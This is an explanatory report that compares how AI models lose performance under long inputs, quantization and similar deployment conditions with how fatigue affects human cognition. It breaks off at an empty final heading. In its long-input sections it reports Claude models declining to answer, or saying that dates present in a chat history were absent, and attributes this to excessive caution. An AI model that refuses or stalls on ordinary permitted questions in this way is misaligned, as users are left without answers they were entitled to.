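# Do Deployment Conditions Degrade AI Capabilities the Way Fatigue Degrades Human Cognition?

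## Capability, performance and how degradation is measured

Developers usually test AI models under good conditions, with short, clean prompts, tasks that take only a few steps, and surrounding software that works. People then use the same models on long documents and day-long jobs, with tools that break and sometimes with users who want the models to fail. Degradation is the fall in performance when a condition worsens and the task stays the same. Tired people show a similar decline, so it is easy to describe a model as "fatigued" when it loses track of its task late in a long session. Whether the word fits depends on what declines, by how much, and how researchers measure it.

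### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that produces text. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that modern language models learn to predict the next word in a sequence, and that training adjusts their parameters (billions of numbers in the large models) until the predictions match real text. The model writes by predicting a token, which is a word or part of one, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again.

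The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. *Demystifying AI Agents* (2025) puts GPT-4's window in 2023 at up to 32,000 tokens, or about 100 pages, and Gemini 1.5's a year later at a million, or about 3,000 pages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares the window to working memory. Long-term knowledge is stored in the parameters, which change only with further training. This matters for any comparison with fatigue because ordinary use leaves the parameters unchanged. If a model gets worse during a session, the cause must be the accumulated contents of the window or the system around the model.

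A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and this text takes up room in the context window like any other. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a language model plus a "harness", the code that assembles each prompt, passes the model's requests to outside software and feeds the replies back. A request of this kind, such as a search engine or database query, is called a tool call. An agent can therefore fail because of its harness or the outside software, even when the model works correctly.

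### Capability and performance

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction between capability and performance, on which the rest of this report depends. A model is given the facts that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 equals x2 plus 46. When asked for x3, it answers 146. When the researchers put 25,000 blank spaces between the problem and the question, the model still restates the facts correctly and works out that x2 is 100. Three steps later, it writes that it does not have the value of x2 and stops without an answer.

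Capability is what a model can do under the best conditions anyone has found for it, while performance is what it does on a given occasion. The sum was plainly within this model's capability. Linguists have drawn a similar line between competence and performance since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate it with a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she has misunderstood the wording of the question. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the capability is absent. The search for better conditions is called elicitation, and it can raise a model's measured capability without any change to the model.

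Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, work through a case that defines capability differently, as average performance across all natural phrasings of a question, good and bad. This average is useful for estimating performance in ordinary use, but the best-case definition suits the study of degradation because it gives a fixed point from which to measure decline.

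The question then has two parts. Does performance fall under deployment conditions in the way it falls in a tired person? And do all skills fall together, as they would if some common resource were running low, or does each condition damage its own set of skills? (Statisticians would look for a general factor, a single dimension behind the scores on many tests.) Six conditions bear on the answer:

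- Long inputs: the prompt runs to thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens.
- Long tasks: the job takes many steps, and later ones depend on earlier ones.
- Distracting material: the prompt contains text that resembles what the task needs and does not help to solve it.
- Reduced numerical precision: the operator stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time (quantization).
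- Failing tools: the software an agent calls returns errors, wrong data or nothing.
- Adversarial pressure: someone pushes the model towards a wrong or forbidden answer.

### The paired design

A test score mixes several things. Jo and Wilson write the score on a question as a sum:

score = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

θ is the model's underlying ability on the question. The next three terms are systematic shifts: s(x) comes from the wording, r(h) from settings such as the amount of randomness in the output, and g(c) from the context. The last term, ε, is noise. If researchers give a model the same question twice, with the same wording and settings, and change only the context, then θ, s(x) and r(h) cancel when they subtract one score from the other. What remains is the effect of the context plus some noise. This is a paired design: same task, one thing changed. Du and colleagues followed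 it when they took existing problems and lengthened them with filler.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses school exams to explain the advantage of comparing scores on the same questions. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. The same gap on the same exam is stronger evidence that the students differ in ability. Wang also points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, which makes it hard to get a second independent answer from the same person. A model can start afresh each time, so in this respect experiments on models are cleaner than any experiment on tired people could be.

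Pairing also makes small losses easier to detect. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ignore the questions on which the two runs agree and count only the flips, the questions that one run got right and the other wrong. If the condition does no harm, flips from right to wrong should be about as common as flips from wrong to right. In one test, they ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with part of its intermediate calculations in 8 bits instead of 16. Its score over 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points. About 2,280 answers flipped, with about 200 more going from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about twice in 100,000 trials. An analysis that treated the two scores as unrelated would have had an error margin more than twice as wide and could easily have missed the loss.

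### Points, retention and log-odds

Suppose a model scores 85% on a four-option test under good conditions and 55% under worse ones. The simplest measure of the decline is the difference, 30 points. Retention is the score under worse conditions divided by the score under good ones, which here is 55/85, or about 65%.

Both figures include lucky guesses. Blind guessing on four options scores 25% on average, so a model that had lost the skill completely would still "retain" 25/85, or 29%, of its score. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate from both scores before dividing, which gives (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 30/60, or 50%. The reasoning is that a model that can solve 80% of the questions and guesses at the rest will score about 80 + 5 = 85%, while one that can solve only half as many, 40%, will score about 40 + 15 = 55%.

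The correction for guessing assumes that a model either solves a question or picks at random. But a model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly more than 25% of the time, and one that stops answering in the required format can score below 25%, which makes the corrected figure negative. The correction is rough, but omitting it is usually worse, especially when comparing a multiple-choice test with one that doesn't offer options.

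We can also express a fall in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. The reason for using log-odds comes from item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for human exams. In the simplest of these models, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a condition that lowers ability by a fixed amount lowers the log-odds by the same amount on every question, easy or hard. In the worked example, the corrected score falls from 80% to 40%, so the odds fall from 4 to 2/3 and the log-odds fall by 1.8.

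The skill that appears to suffer most can depend on the measure used. Du and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with 30,000 filler tokens between the problem and the question, masked so that the model could not attend to them. The measures below are derived from the model's scores on three tests: adding up variables, answering four-option questions on many subjects (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

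| Test | Score without and with filler | Points lost | Retention | Retention, corrected for guessing | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% → 47.0% | 50.0 | 48% | 48% | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 62.8% → 41.7% | 21.1 | 66% | 44% | 1.3 (corrected scores) |
| HumanEval | 57.3% → 7.3% | 50.0 | 13% | 13% | 2.8 |

Scores on the sums and the programs fell by the same number of points. The programs retained a much smaller share of their original score, but the sums fell further in log-odds. MMLU retained the largest share of the three before correcting for guessing, and slightly less than the sums after correction. Any claim that one skill held up better than another therefore has to specify the scale, and should preferably be shown to hold on more than one.

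### Ceiling and floor effects

Much of this disagreement comes from the ends of the scale. Suppose a condition divides the odds of a right answer by four on every test. A model that starts at 98% drops to about 92%, one that starts at 70% drops to 37%, and one that starts at 5% drops to 1.3%. The losses are 5.5, 33 and less than 4 points, although the log-odds fall by the same amount each time. On an easy test, a model can lose some ability before its score moves much (a ceiling effect). On a very hard test, the score is already too low to fall much further (a floor effect).

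A decline may not show up at all when a model scores 100%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 100% on the variable sums at every length that Du and colleagues tried, up to 30,000 blank spaces, but lost 7 points on school mathematics problems at the longest length. The sums may have been too easy to show a loss, so these results do not establish that length harms its mathematics but not its addition. Converting the scores to log-odds does not help, because log-odds are infinite at 100%. Even near 100%, they depend on a handful of questions. If Llama had started at 99% on the sums instead of 97%, its loss in log-odds would have been 4.7 instead of 3.6.

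The practical remedy is to choose questions in the middle of the range. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of a harder version of MMLU. The model got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. The researchers dropped these questions and compared the original model with a version compressed to 4 bits. The remaining questions still contained 2,116 of the 2,472 flips, so the dropped questions, nearly half of the test, had contributed very little to detecting a loss.

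### Run-to-run variation

A paired design does not cancel the noise term. Models usually pick each token partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so two runs of the same question can diverge early and end in different answers. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but in practice a little remains, because tiny rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical run at temperature zero, 1.3% of the answers flipped. Changing the chips or serving software, which in theory should make no difference, flipped up to 2.8%.

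Those flips nearly balanced out, so the average moved by no more than 0.14 points. Averages can also hide larger changes. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 150 tool-calling tasks and reworded the requests in four ways that kept their meaning. No model's average moved by more than about two points between wordings, but the set of tasks it passed changed a good deal more than it did on reruns with the same wording.

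Agent tests can be far noisier than this. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, evaluated one unchanged set-up 23 times on a tool-use benchmark and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of the spread came from the grader, a language model whose verdicts vary. A researcher who happened to get the highest score first, and the lowest after introducing a stressful condition, would report 75% retention even if the condition had no effect.

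Studies of degradation therefore need a baseline of reruns, which repeat the same task under the same good conditions to show how much scores vary on their own. Many studies lack one. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how far typos, padding and paraphrases lower the scores of recent models, and they concede that a single run per condition cannot separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation. Their headline figure for each type of change is the drop to the worst variant. The lowest of several noisy scores will tend to fall below the baseline even if the changes are harmless, so such figures probably overstate the loss somewhat.

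Rerunning a benchmark helps more with paired comparisons than with measuring a single model's score. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, analysed 15,840 runs on coding problems and found that repetition could narrow the error margin of a model's score by at most 23%. Two or three runs were enough to estimate the variation. Wang found larger gains when comparing models. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing their scores on each problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. These findings are compatible because most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from the choice of questions, which reruns cannot reduce. Pairing removes much of that uncertainty, so noise between runs makes up a large part of what remains.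 Studies of degradation compare paired scores, so they can benefit more from reruns than Zhou's figure suggests.

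## What fatigue does to human cognition

Research on human fatigue also compares scores under good and bad conditions, by testing people when they are rested and again when they are tired. But people usually do better the second time they take a test, and this gain from practice can hide the loss from fatigue. The word "fatigue" also covers several things that people can experience separately.

### Sleep loss, long work and feeling tired

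Experimenters study sleep loss by keeping people awake for a night or two (total sleep deprivation) or by letting them spend only a few hours in bed on several nights in a row (partial sleep deprivation). Time on task refers to the decline in performance over a long stretch of work, which can happen to someone who slept well. People report the feeling of tiredness themselves, for example by marking a point on a scale from 0 to 100.

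Behrens, Gube and colleagues (2022) review the field in *Fatigue and Human Performance*. They distinguish "performance fatigue", a measured decline in performance, from "perceived fatigue", the feeling of being tired, and note that either can change without the other. They also set aside the lasting tiredness that accompanies illnesses such as multiple sclerosis. The comparison with AI models concerns only temporary fatigue.

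Sleep loss seems to affect mood more than either mental or physical performance. *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (Pilcher and Huffcutt, 1996) found this pattern after pooling 19 studies. People are also poor judges of their own performance. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* found that sleep-deprived people rated their performance lower than rested people rated theirs. But in both groups, people who scored above the median recognized this only slightly more often than chance.

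### Which skills sleep loss damages

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) gives the fullest comparison across skills. It combined 70 articles covering 1,533 people who had gone without sleep for one or two nights. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means performance got worse.

| Skill | Example of a test | Effect on accuracy | Effect on speed |
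|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Press a button when a signal appears | −0.762 (missed or very late responses) | −0.732 |
| Working memory | Compare an item with one held in mind | −0.555 | −0.515 |
| Complex attention | Name the ink colour of a colour word | −0.479 | −0.312 |
| Short-term memory | Recall a list of words | −0.383 | – |
| Processing speed | Swap digits for symbols against the clock | −0.245 (not significant) | −0.302 |
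| Reasoning | Complete a visual pattern | −0.125 (not significant) | – |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average sleepless person scores below about 78% of rested people when the effect is −0.762, and below about 55% when it is −0.125. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The effects differed between skills by more than chance would explain. Within each skill, accuracy and speed suffered about equally, so people were not simply trading one for the other.

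Fatigue may still impair reasoning. The result for reasoning rests on only 12 effect sizes, including some large losses in small studies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.02. But even the bottom of that range is a much smaller loss than the one in simple attention. Lim and Dinges also grouped vocabulary and other stored knowledge with reasoning, and such knowledge tends to be stable in almost any mental state.

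*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (Lo, Groeger et al., 2012) reports results from 36 people who each took all the tests, whereas a meta-analysis mostly compares different people in different laboratories. Each person spent two 12-day periods in the laboratory, with ten hours in bed on seven nights of one period and six hours on seven nights of the other. The shorter nights cut their actual sleep from 8.6 hours to 5.8. Both periods ended with about 40 hours awake.

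In the study's vigilance test, people waited for a signal that came at unpredictable moments and pressed a button as soon as they noticed it. After six short nights, the speed of the slowest tenth of responses was 80% of its starting level, compared with 93% after six long nights. The working memory test was the 3-back, in which people see a series of items and say whether each matches the one three places earlier. Accuracy on this test stayed at 99% of its starting level. On the second day without any sleep, vigilance speed was about half what it had been on the first, while 3-back accuracy was still about 91%.

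These retention figures exaggerate the contrast between vigilance and working memory. Guessing gives about 0.5 on the accuracy scale that Lo and colleagues used, so for someone who started at 0.9, a retention of 91% becomes about 80% after correcting for guessing. The vigilance figure covers only the slowest responses, where momentary inattention shows most. But vigilance also declined more than working memory when the researchers compared standardised effect sizes. Performance declined no more on harder versions of the memory test than on easy ones.

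Smaller studies also find uneven damage, although they often can't show that a skill was unaffected. *Sleep deprivation impairs cognitive performance, alters task-associated cerebral blood flow* (Csipo, Lipecz et al., 2021) tested ten young men on computerised tasks before and after 24 hours awake. Reaction time and sustained attention got worse, while spatial working memory, visual memory and visual matching did not change significantly. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a large loss. In a separate 2-back test, median accuracy went from 98.3% to 96.7%, so a ceiling effect may have hidden some of the damage.

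Practice also complicates such results. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, people responded about 10% more slowly on the vigilance test after sleep deprivation but faster on several other tests, including one of memory for objects. They were probably faster on those tests because they had learned them in the rested session.

*Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes* (García, Del Angel and colleagues, 2021) tested one group after 24 hours awake and had a second group take the same tests on the same schedule after normal sleep. The sleep-deprived group had significant losses in general alertness, selective and sustained attention, and the ability to suppress a habitual response. The paper does not list a significant loss in working memory.

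Sleep loss impairs attention most, but it also impairs learning. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, a pair of meta-analyses, losing sleep before studying something lowers later memory of it by 0.62 standard deviations, and losing sleep afterwards lowers it by 0.28.

### What long work does

*A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (Mangin, Audiffren et al., 2022) cites an experiment in which three hours of work lengthened reaction times by about 5% and increased missed signals by 71%. In the paper's own experiment, 83 people spent half an hour on a version of the Stroop task. They saw colour words printed in the wrong colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and a shape indicated whether to read the word or name the ink colour. A combined measure of speed and errors was 3% worse in the last quarter of the session than in the first.

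The participants then squeezed a handgrip until exhaustion and gave up about 8% sooner than they did after watching a nature documentary. People who declined more on the Stroop task also tended to give up sooner, but the correlation was weak (0.27, or about 7% of the variation between people). Boredom correlated with decline on the Stroop task at least as strongly.

*Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests* (Steinborn, Flehmig and colleagues, 2010) separated fatigue from practice. In the study, 100 people did mental arithmetic for 50 minutes, and again a week later. In the first session they got faster, from 1.40 seconds per problem to 1.20, so average speed alone would have shown no fatigue. But their response times became more uneven, with the standard deviation rising from 46% of the average to 50%.

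Part of that rise came from the falling average. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the absolute spread shrank a little in the first session. The second session is better evidence of fatigue, because most of the gain from practice was over by then and the absolute spread still grew from roughly 0.49 seconds to 0.52, while errors rose from 1.4% to 1.9%.

The week of rest between the sessions brought the unevenness back to 46%, but people kept what they had learned. They began the second session faster than they had finished the first.

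Recovery from sleep loss can be slower. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* (Mathew, Strayer and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which vigilance was still impaired after recovery sleep following several short nights. The impairment also varies with time of day. When Lo and colleagues kept people awake after a week of short nights, the harm from those nights almost disappeared in the evening and was greatest in the early morning.

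### Effort can hide fatigue

In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) asked students to do a 2-back memory test for 60 to 90 minutes while a control group watched relaxing videos. The students reported getting more tired and putting in a great deal of effort, but their accuracy rose from 73% in the first block to 85% in the fourth, then stayed about level.

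People probably compensated by trying harder. Practice may have helped too, since the early gains were so large. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues mention another experiment in which half an hour of the 2-back test produced no decline but half an hour of an easier version did. A demanding task may keep people engaged, so they don't have to make themselves concentrate as they would on a dull one.

Fatigue may have affected the students' decisions after the session. Both groups chose between guaranteed sums of money and gambles before and after it. On average, the tired students were as willing to take risks as before, but individuals were less consistent. For gambles with known odds of winning money, the correlation between a person's attitude to risk before and after the session was 0.94 in the control group and 0.56 in the tired group.

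The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data. Five of their ten comparisons of consistency were significant, but only one would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The result is a good reason to look for hidden impairments from fatigue, but weak evidence of this one.

### Lapses and differences between people

Tired people respond almost normally much of the time, but now and then they respond very late or not at all. In vigilance tests, researchers usually count any response that takes half a second or more as a lapse. Steinborn and colleagues describe similar "mental blocks" during long work, which become more frequent even while a person's fastest responses often stay as fast as before. An average can hide these occasional failures, which may matter far more than the average does. Lim and Dinges point out that a driver whose eyes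 close for four seconds can leave the road.

People also differ greatly in how much sleep loss affects them. Mathew and colleagues cite an estimate that stable differences between people account for 58% of the variation in lapses during total sleep deprivation. The same people tend to suffer when researchers repeat the experiment. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, average reaction time rose by 30 milliseconds, while the standard deviation between people rose from 28 to 75 milliseconds. A modest average loss can therefore include large losses in some people and almost none in others.

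### Three explanations

One explanation is that mental work uses up a limited resource. The best-known version is the psychologist Roy Baumeister's "strength model", in which self-control tires with use like a muscle. The model predicts that a demanding task will harm performance on a later task, even an unrelated one, until the person has rested.

A second group of explanations holds that fatigue changes motivation, so that tired people could carry on but find the work less and less worth the effort. Behrens and colleagues describe a view that mental fatigue exists to turn people towards more rewarding or easier activities. The link with boredom that Mangin and colleagues found fits this account. The gambling experiment by Mullette-Gillman and colleagues fits it less well. They expected tired students to stop calculating what each gamble was worth and look only at the chance of winning,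 which takes less effort, but on average the students did not make this switch.

The vigilance hypothesis holds that sleep loss mainly impairs the ability to stay attentive, and that other skills suffer because they depend on attention. Lim and Dinges favour this view for practical purposes, since simple attention had the largest losses in their data. But Lo and colleagues argue that if attention supported all the higher skills, such a large fall in vigilance should have impaired working memory much more than it did.

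Mathew and colleagues tested whether impaired attention explains the other cognitive losses from short sleep. They limited 15 young men to five hours in bed for five nights. Men whose attention held up improved with practice on a 2-back memory test, while those who had many more lapses did not, as the hypothesis predicts. However, memory for objects got worse over the study whether or not a man's attention held up. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but impaired attention probably explains only some of the losses.

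These explanations are compatible and may apply to different kinds of fatigue. The evidence for impaired attention is strongest in studies of sleep loss, while motivation seems more relevant to long, dull work. The idea of a depleted resource has the weakest support.

### Findings that failed to replicate

Most of the evidence for a depleted resource came from experiments on "ego depletion", the supposed weakening of self-control after use. In a typical experiment, some people do a task that requires self-control while others do an easier version, and then everyone takes a second test of self-control. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their meta-analysis of published studies had found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. When other researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish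 positive results, the effect fell to about zero.

Large replications followed, including one in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants that found no reliable effect. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication's first task was too weak because participants crossed out the letter "e" according to complicated rules but, unlike in the original version, had not first formed a habit they then had to resist.

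Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested ego depletion again in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people and a choice of two procedures. The effect size was 0.06, which was not significant, and the data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of about the expected size. An exploratory analysis found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, maintain that even this test leaves the question open. But if ego depletion exists in the form these experiments test, it must be far smaller than the early studies suggested.

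A related claim is that only people who believe willpower is limited show the ego-depletion effect. It came from a study of 60 people. *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (Carruth, Ramos and Miyake, 2023) describes that study's statistics as shaky.

None of this disproves fatigue from long work, because the first task in an ego-depletion experiment can last as little as three to ten minutes, and the effects of working for 30 minutes or several hours may have other causes. But even for long work, the evidence is patchier than everyday experience suggests. Mangin and colleagues found 56 studies in which a long, tiring task preceded a second one, and only ten reported whether performance declined during the tiring task.

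In the comparisons by Lim and Dinges and by Lo and colleagues, sleep loss harmed simple attention most. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* did find moderate harm to people's ability to hold back a response, but the popular idea that sleep loss especially damages planning, self-control and other "executive" functions has also held up poorly.

### Five signatures of fatigue

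Five features distinguish fatigue from other causes of a low score, and they will serve as tests for AI models under each of the six deployment conditions.

- **It builds up with work.** Performance falls as work accumulates, even though the questions get no harder. With sleep loss, hours awake take the place of hours worked.
- **Rest reverses it.** Performance recovers after a break or sleep, without new training or an easier task.
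- **Effort can mask it.** Trying harder keeps the score up for a while, possibly at a cost to later tasks. This is the hardest signature to establish, because practice can also keep a score steady.
- **It makes performance more variable.** The best responses stay nearly as good as before, while bad ones become more common.
- **It is broad but uneven across skills.** Many skills decline together but by different amounts. In people who have lost sleep, simple attention declines most and reasoning least.

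## Long inputs

The first signature of fatigue is a decline that builds up while the questions get no harder. It is easy to look for in a language model by keeping the question the same and adding more text around it. Performance usually falls, which developers call "context rot". The term covers three different failures: the model may not find the passage it needs, it may find several that look right and use the wrong one, or it may have the right passage and still do worse simply because the input is long.

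Longer inputs often require more steps of work, and some operators process them at lower numerical precision. Either difference can be mistaken for harm from length itself, so a fair test has to hold both constant.

### How a model looks back over its input

Language models connect one part of a text with another through attention. When a model processes a token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones and gives each a match score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information stored for the earlier tokens. If token i has the score s_i, its weight is:

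weight of i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Every added token increases the denominator of the attention softmax, even if the token is irrelevant to the question. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and all the filler tokens score 0. The relevant token gets 75% of the weight with 1,000 filler tokens, but only 9% with 30,000. If it scored 12, it would still get 84% with 30,000. Dilution harms weak matches much more than strong ones, and training that sharpens the scores can offset much of it. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and across many layers, so this example is only a rough guide.

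Attention by itself does not account for word order, so developers add a position encoding that marks each token's place. In many models, the match score between two tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are. In training text, related words are far more often close together than 30,000 tokens apart, so a model may handle long distances badly even when the input contains nothing irrelevant.

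### Chroma's tests of context rot

The term "context rot" is closely associated with Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. The company therefore benefits if customers believe long inputs make models perform worse, though it also published the code for its experiments.

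In most of the experiments, Chroma hid one sentence, the "needle", in long text from essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. It kept the question and needle fixed while adding filler, and tested eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. In the usual version of this test, the needle is easy to find because it shares many words with the question. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some close to the question in meaning and others only loosely related.

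With short inputs, the stronger models did well even on the loosely related needles, so they could do the task. As the filler grew, performance fell faster on those needles than on the close matches. Dilution would produce this pattern, but Chroma did not examine the models' attention. The needle's position made no notable difference, although earlier studies had found that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

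Chroma then took a needle that was easy to find and added distractors. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The needle was the classmate's advice to write every week, and one distractor was a college professor's advice to write every day. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm was greater in longer inputs. Claude models often responded that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a wrong answer confidently.

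Models did better when the filler's sentences were shuffled than when they formed a coherent essay. This was the oddest result, because a stray sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma offers no firm explanation. The number of tokens cannot fully explain the models' performance, because the shuffled and unshuffled inputs were equally long.

A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about a user's past chats. The models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did better with the short version. Letting a model reason before it answered raised both scores but did not close the gap. The experiment cannot separate the causes, because the full history is longer, contains distractors and requires the model to search. Some of the loss also came from excessive caution. For example, Claude Sonnet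 4 answered that the chat history did not give two dates that were in it.

Chroma also asked models to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. Accuracy fell as the sequence grew, but longer sequences also required more writing, which gave the models more chances to make mistakes. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, sometimes stopped copying and wrote passages such as "I'm not in the mood. I need to chill out." This is weak evidence of fatigue, because a model trained on human writing can produce a tired person's sentences without being in a similar state. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output broke down into strings of hyphens and nonsense syllables.

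### Reciting a problem and failing to solve it

In Chroma's tests, the models always had to search through filler. Du and colleagues tried to remove the need to search. They split short problems into evidence (the facts) and a question, then put filler between the two. In one test the model had to copy out the evidence and the question exactly, and in a separate test it had to solve the problem.

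Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without an error when given 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, as many as it did with no filler. But its accuracy in solving them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. After correction for guessing, its score with filler was 37% of its score without it. Mistral 7B, another small model, recited 99% of the variable sums perfectly but solved 2% of them, down from 68%.

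These results prove less than they seem to, because a model that can recite a passage when told to may still fail to look it up when prompted only for the answer. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank space, which contains almost nothing the model could confuse with the evidence. They then masked the filler, so that only the distance between the evidence and the question remained. They also tried putting the blank space before the whole problem, which kept the evidence next to the question. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

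| Test | Essays | Blank space | Masked filler | Blank space before the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

On MMLU, the content of the filler hardly mattered. Llama's score fell 24 points when the filler was essays and 21 points when it was blank space. On the sums, essays lowered scores much more than blank space did, so the words must have caused a good part of the loss.

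Masking rules out both a failed search and dilution, because the filler gets no attention weight. The remaining possible cause is the distance between the evidence and the question. Blank space before the problem doesn't change that distance, so the losses in the last column probably come from attention to the blanks. Distance and attention to filler therefore both seem to do harm, at least in small models. Du and colleagues favour the explanation based on distance and attribute the problem to the range of positions used in training, but they did not retrain a model to check.

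The table also shows that masked filler did more harm than essays on school mathematics, which is puzzling because masked filler should be the mildest kind. A gap of 30,000 hidden tokens is unlike anything in ordinary training text, and this may itself do some damage. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points mean little. This matters less for the largest losses, since 50 points on HumanEval is 82 of its 164 programs.

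The blank spaces matter most for the comparison with fatigue because they contain no work. Llama's losses also began early. With essays as filler, it lost 59 of its 85 points on the sums within the first 7,500 tokens of a 128,000-token context window. Ordinary fatigue would not explain a decline this large in a person after a few pages.

### Uneven losses across models and tasks

Larger commercial models lost less on most tests. The next table shows the score change in points when Du and colleagues put 30,000 blank spaces between the evidence and the question.

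| Model | School mathematics | MMLU | HumanEval | Variable sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | −6.0 | −67.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 | −48.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −30.0 | −14.0 | −11.0 | −28.0 |

Two of Claude's results are missing because the paper prints identical figures for HumanEval and the variable sums, apparently by mistake. (It also calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 in another.)

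Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, but it probably did not lose the knowledge. The lower score is well below the guessing rate, so Claude must often have failed to give a usable answer. The prompt asked for just the number of the correct option, so a refusal or a comment about the strange blank space would have counted as wrong. Chroma found that Claude models often decline to answer, which makes this explanation more likely, though Du and colleagues do not break down the errors.

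Even without that figure, the pattern is irregular. Of the four tests, Llama held up best on school mathematics, while Mistral and GPT-4o lost the most points on it and Gemini improved. The mathematics prompts already included worked steps, so they tested reading at least as much as calculation. If length used up a resource shared by all skills, we would expect the same tasks to decline most across models. These results don't support that idea, but they are weak evidence against it because each test was run only once.

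### Starting afresh

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy. They asked the model to recite the relevant information, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. This is like copying the useful part of a long chat into a new one.

Reciting the facts first raised Mistral's score on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler from 35.5% to 66.7%. Mistral had scored 70.6% without filler, so reciting recovered most of the loss. It also raised the score without filler to 76.2%, so it helps somewhat even when length is not a problem. GPT-4o had a smaller loss to recover on a set of questions about collections of documents, scoring 71.2% at 4,000 tokens and 63.2% at 128,000. Reciting first raised these scores to 73.2% and 65.4%, which left the gap almost unchanged.

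The remedy works only if the model can find the right passages. When it can, its performance recovers immediately. Mistral needed only a shorter prompt, whereas a sleep-deprived person needs sleep and may still be impaired afterwards.

### Frontier models in late 2026

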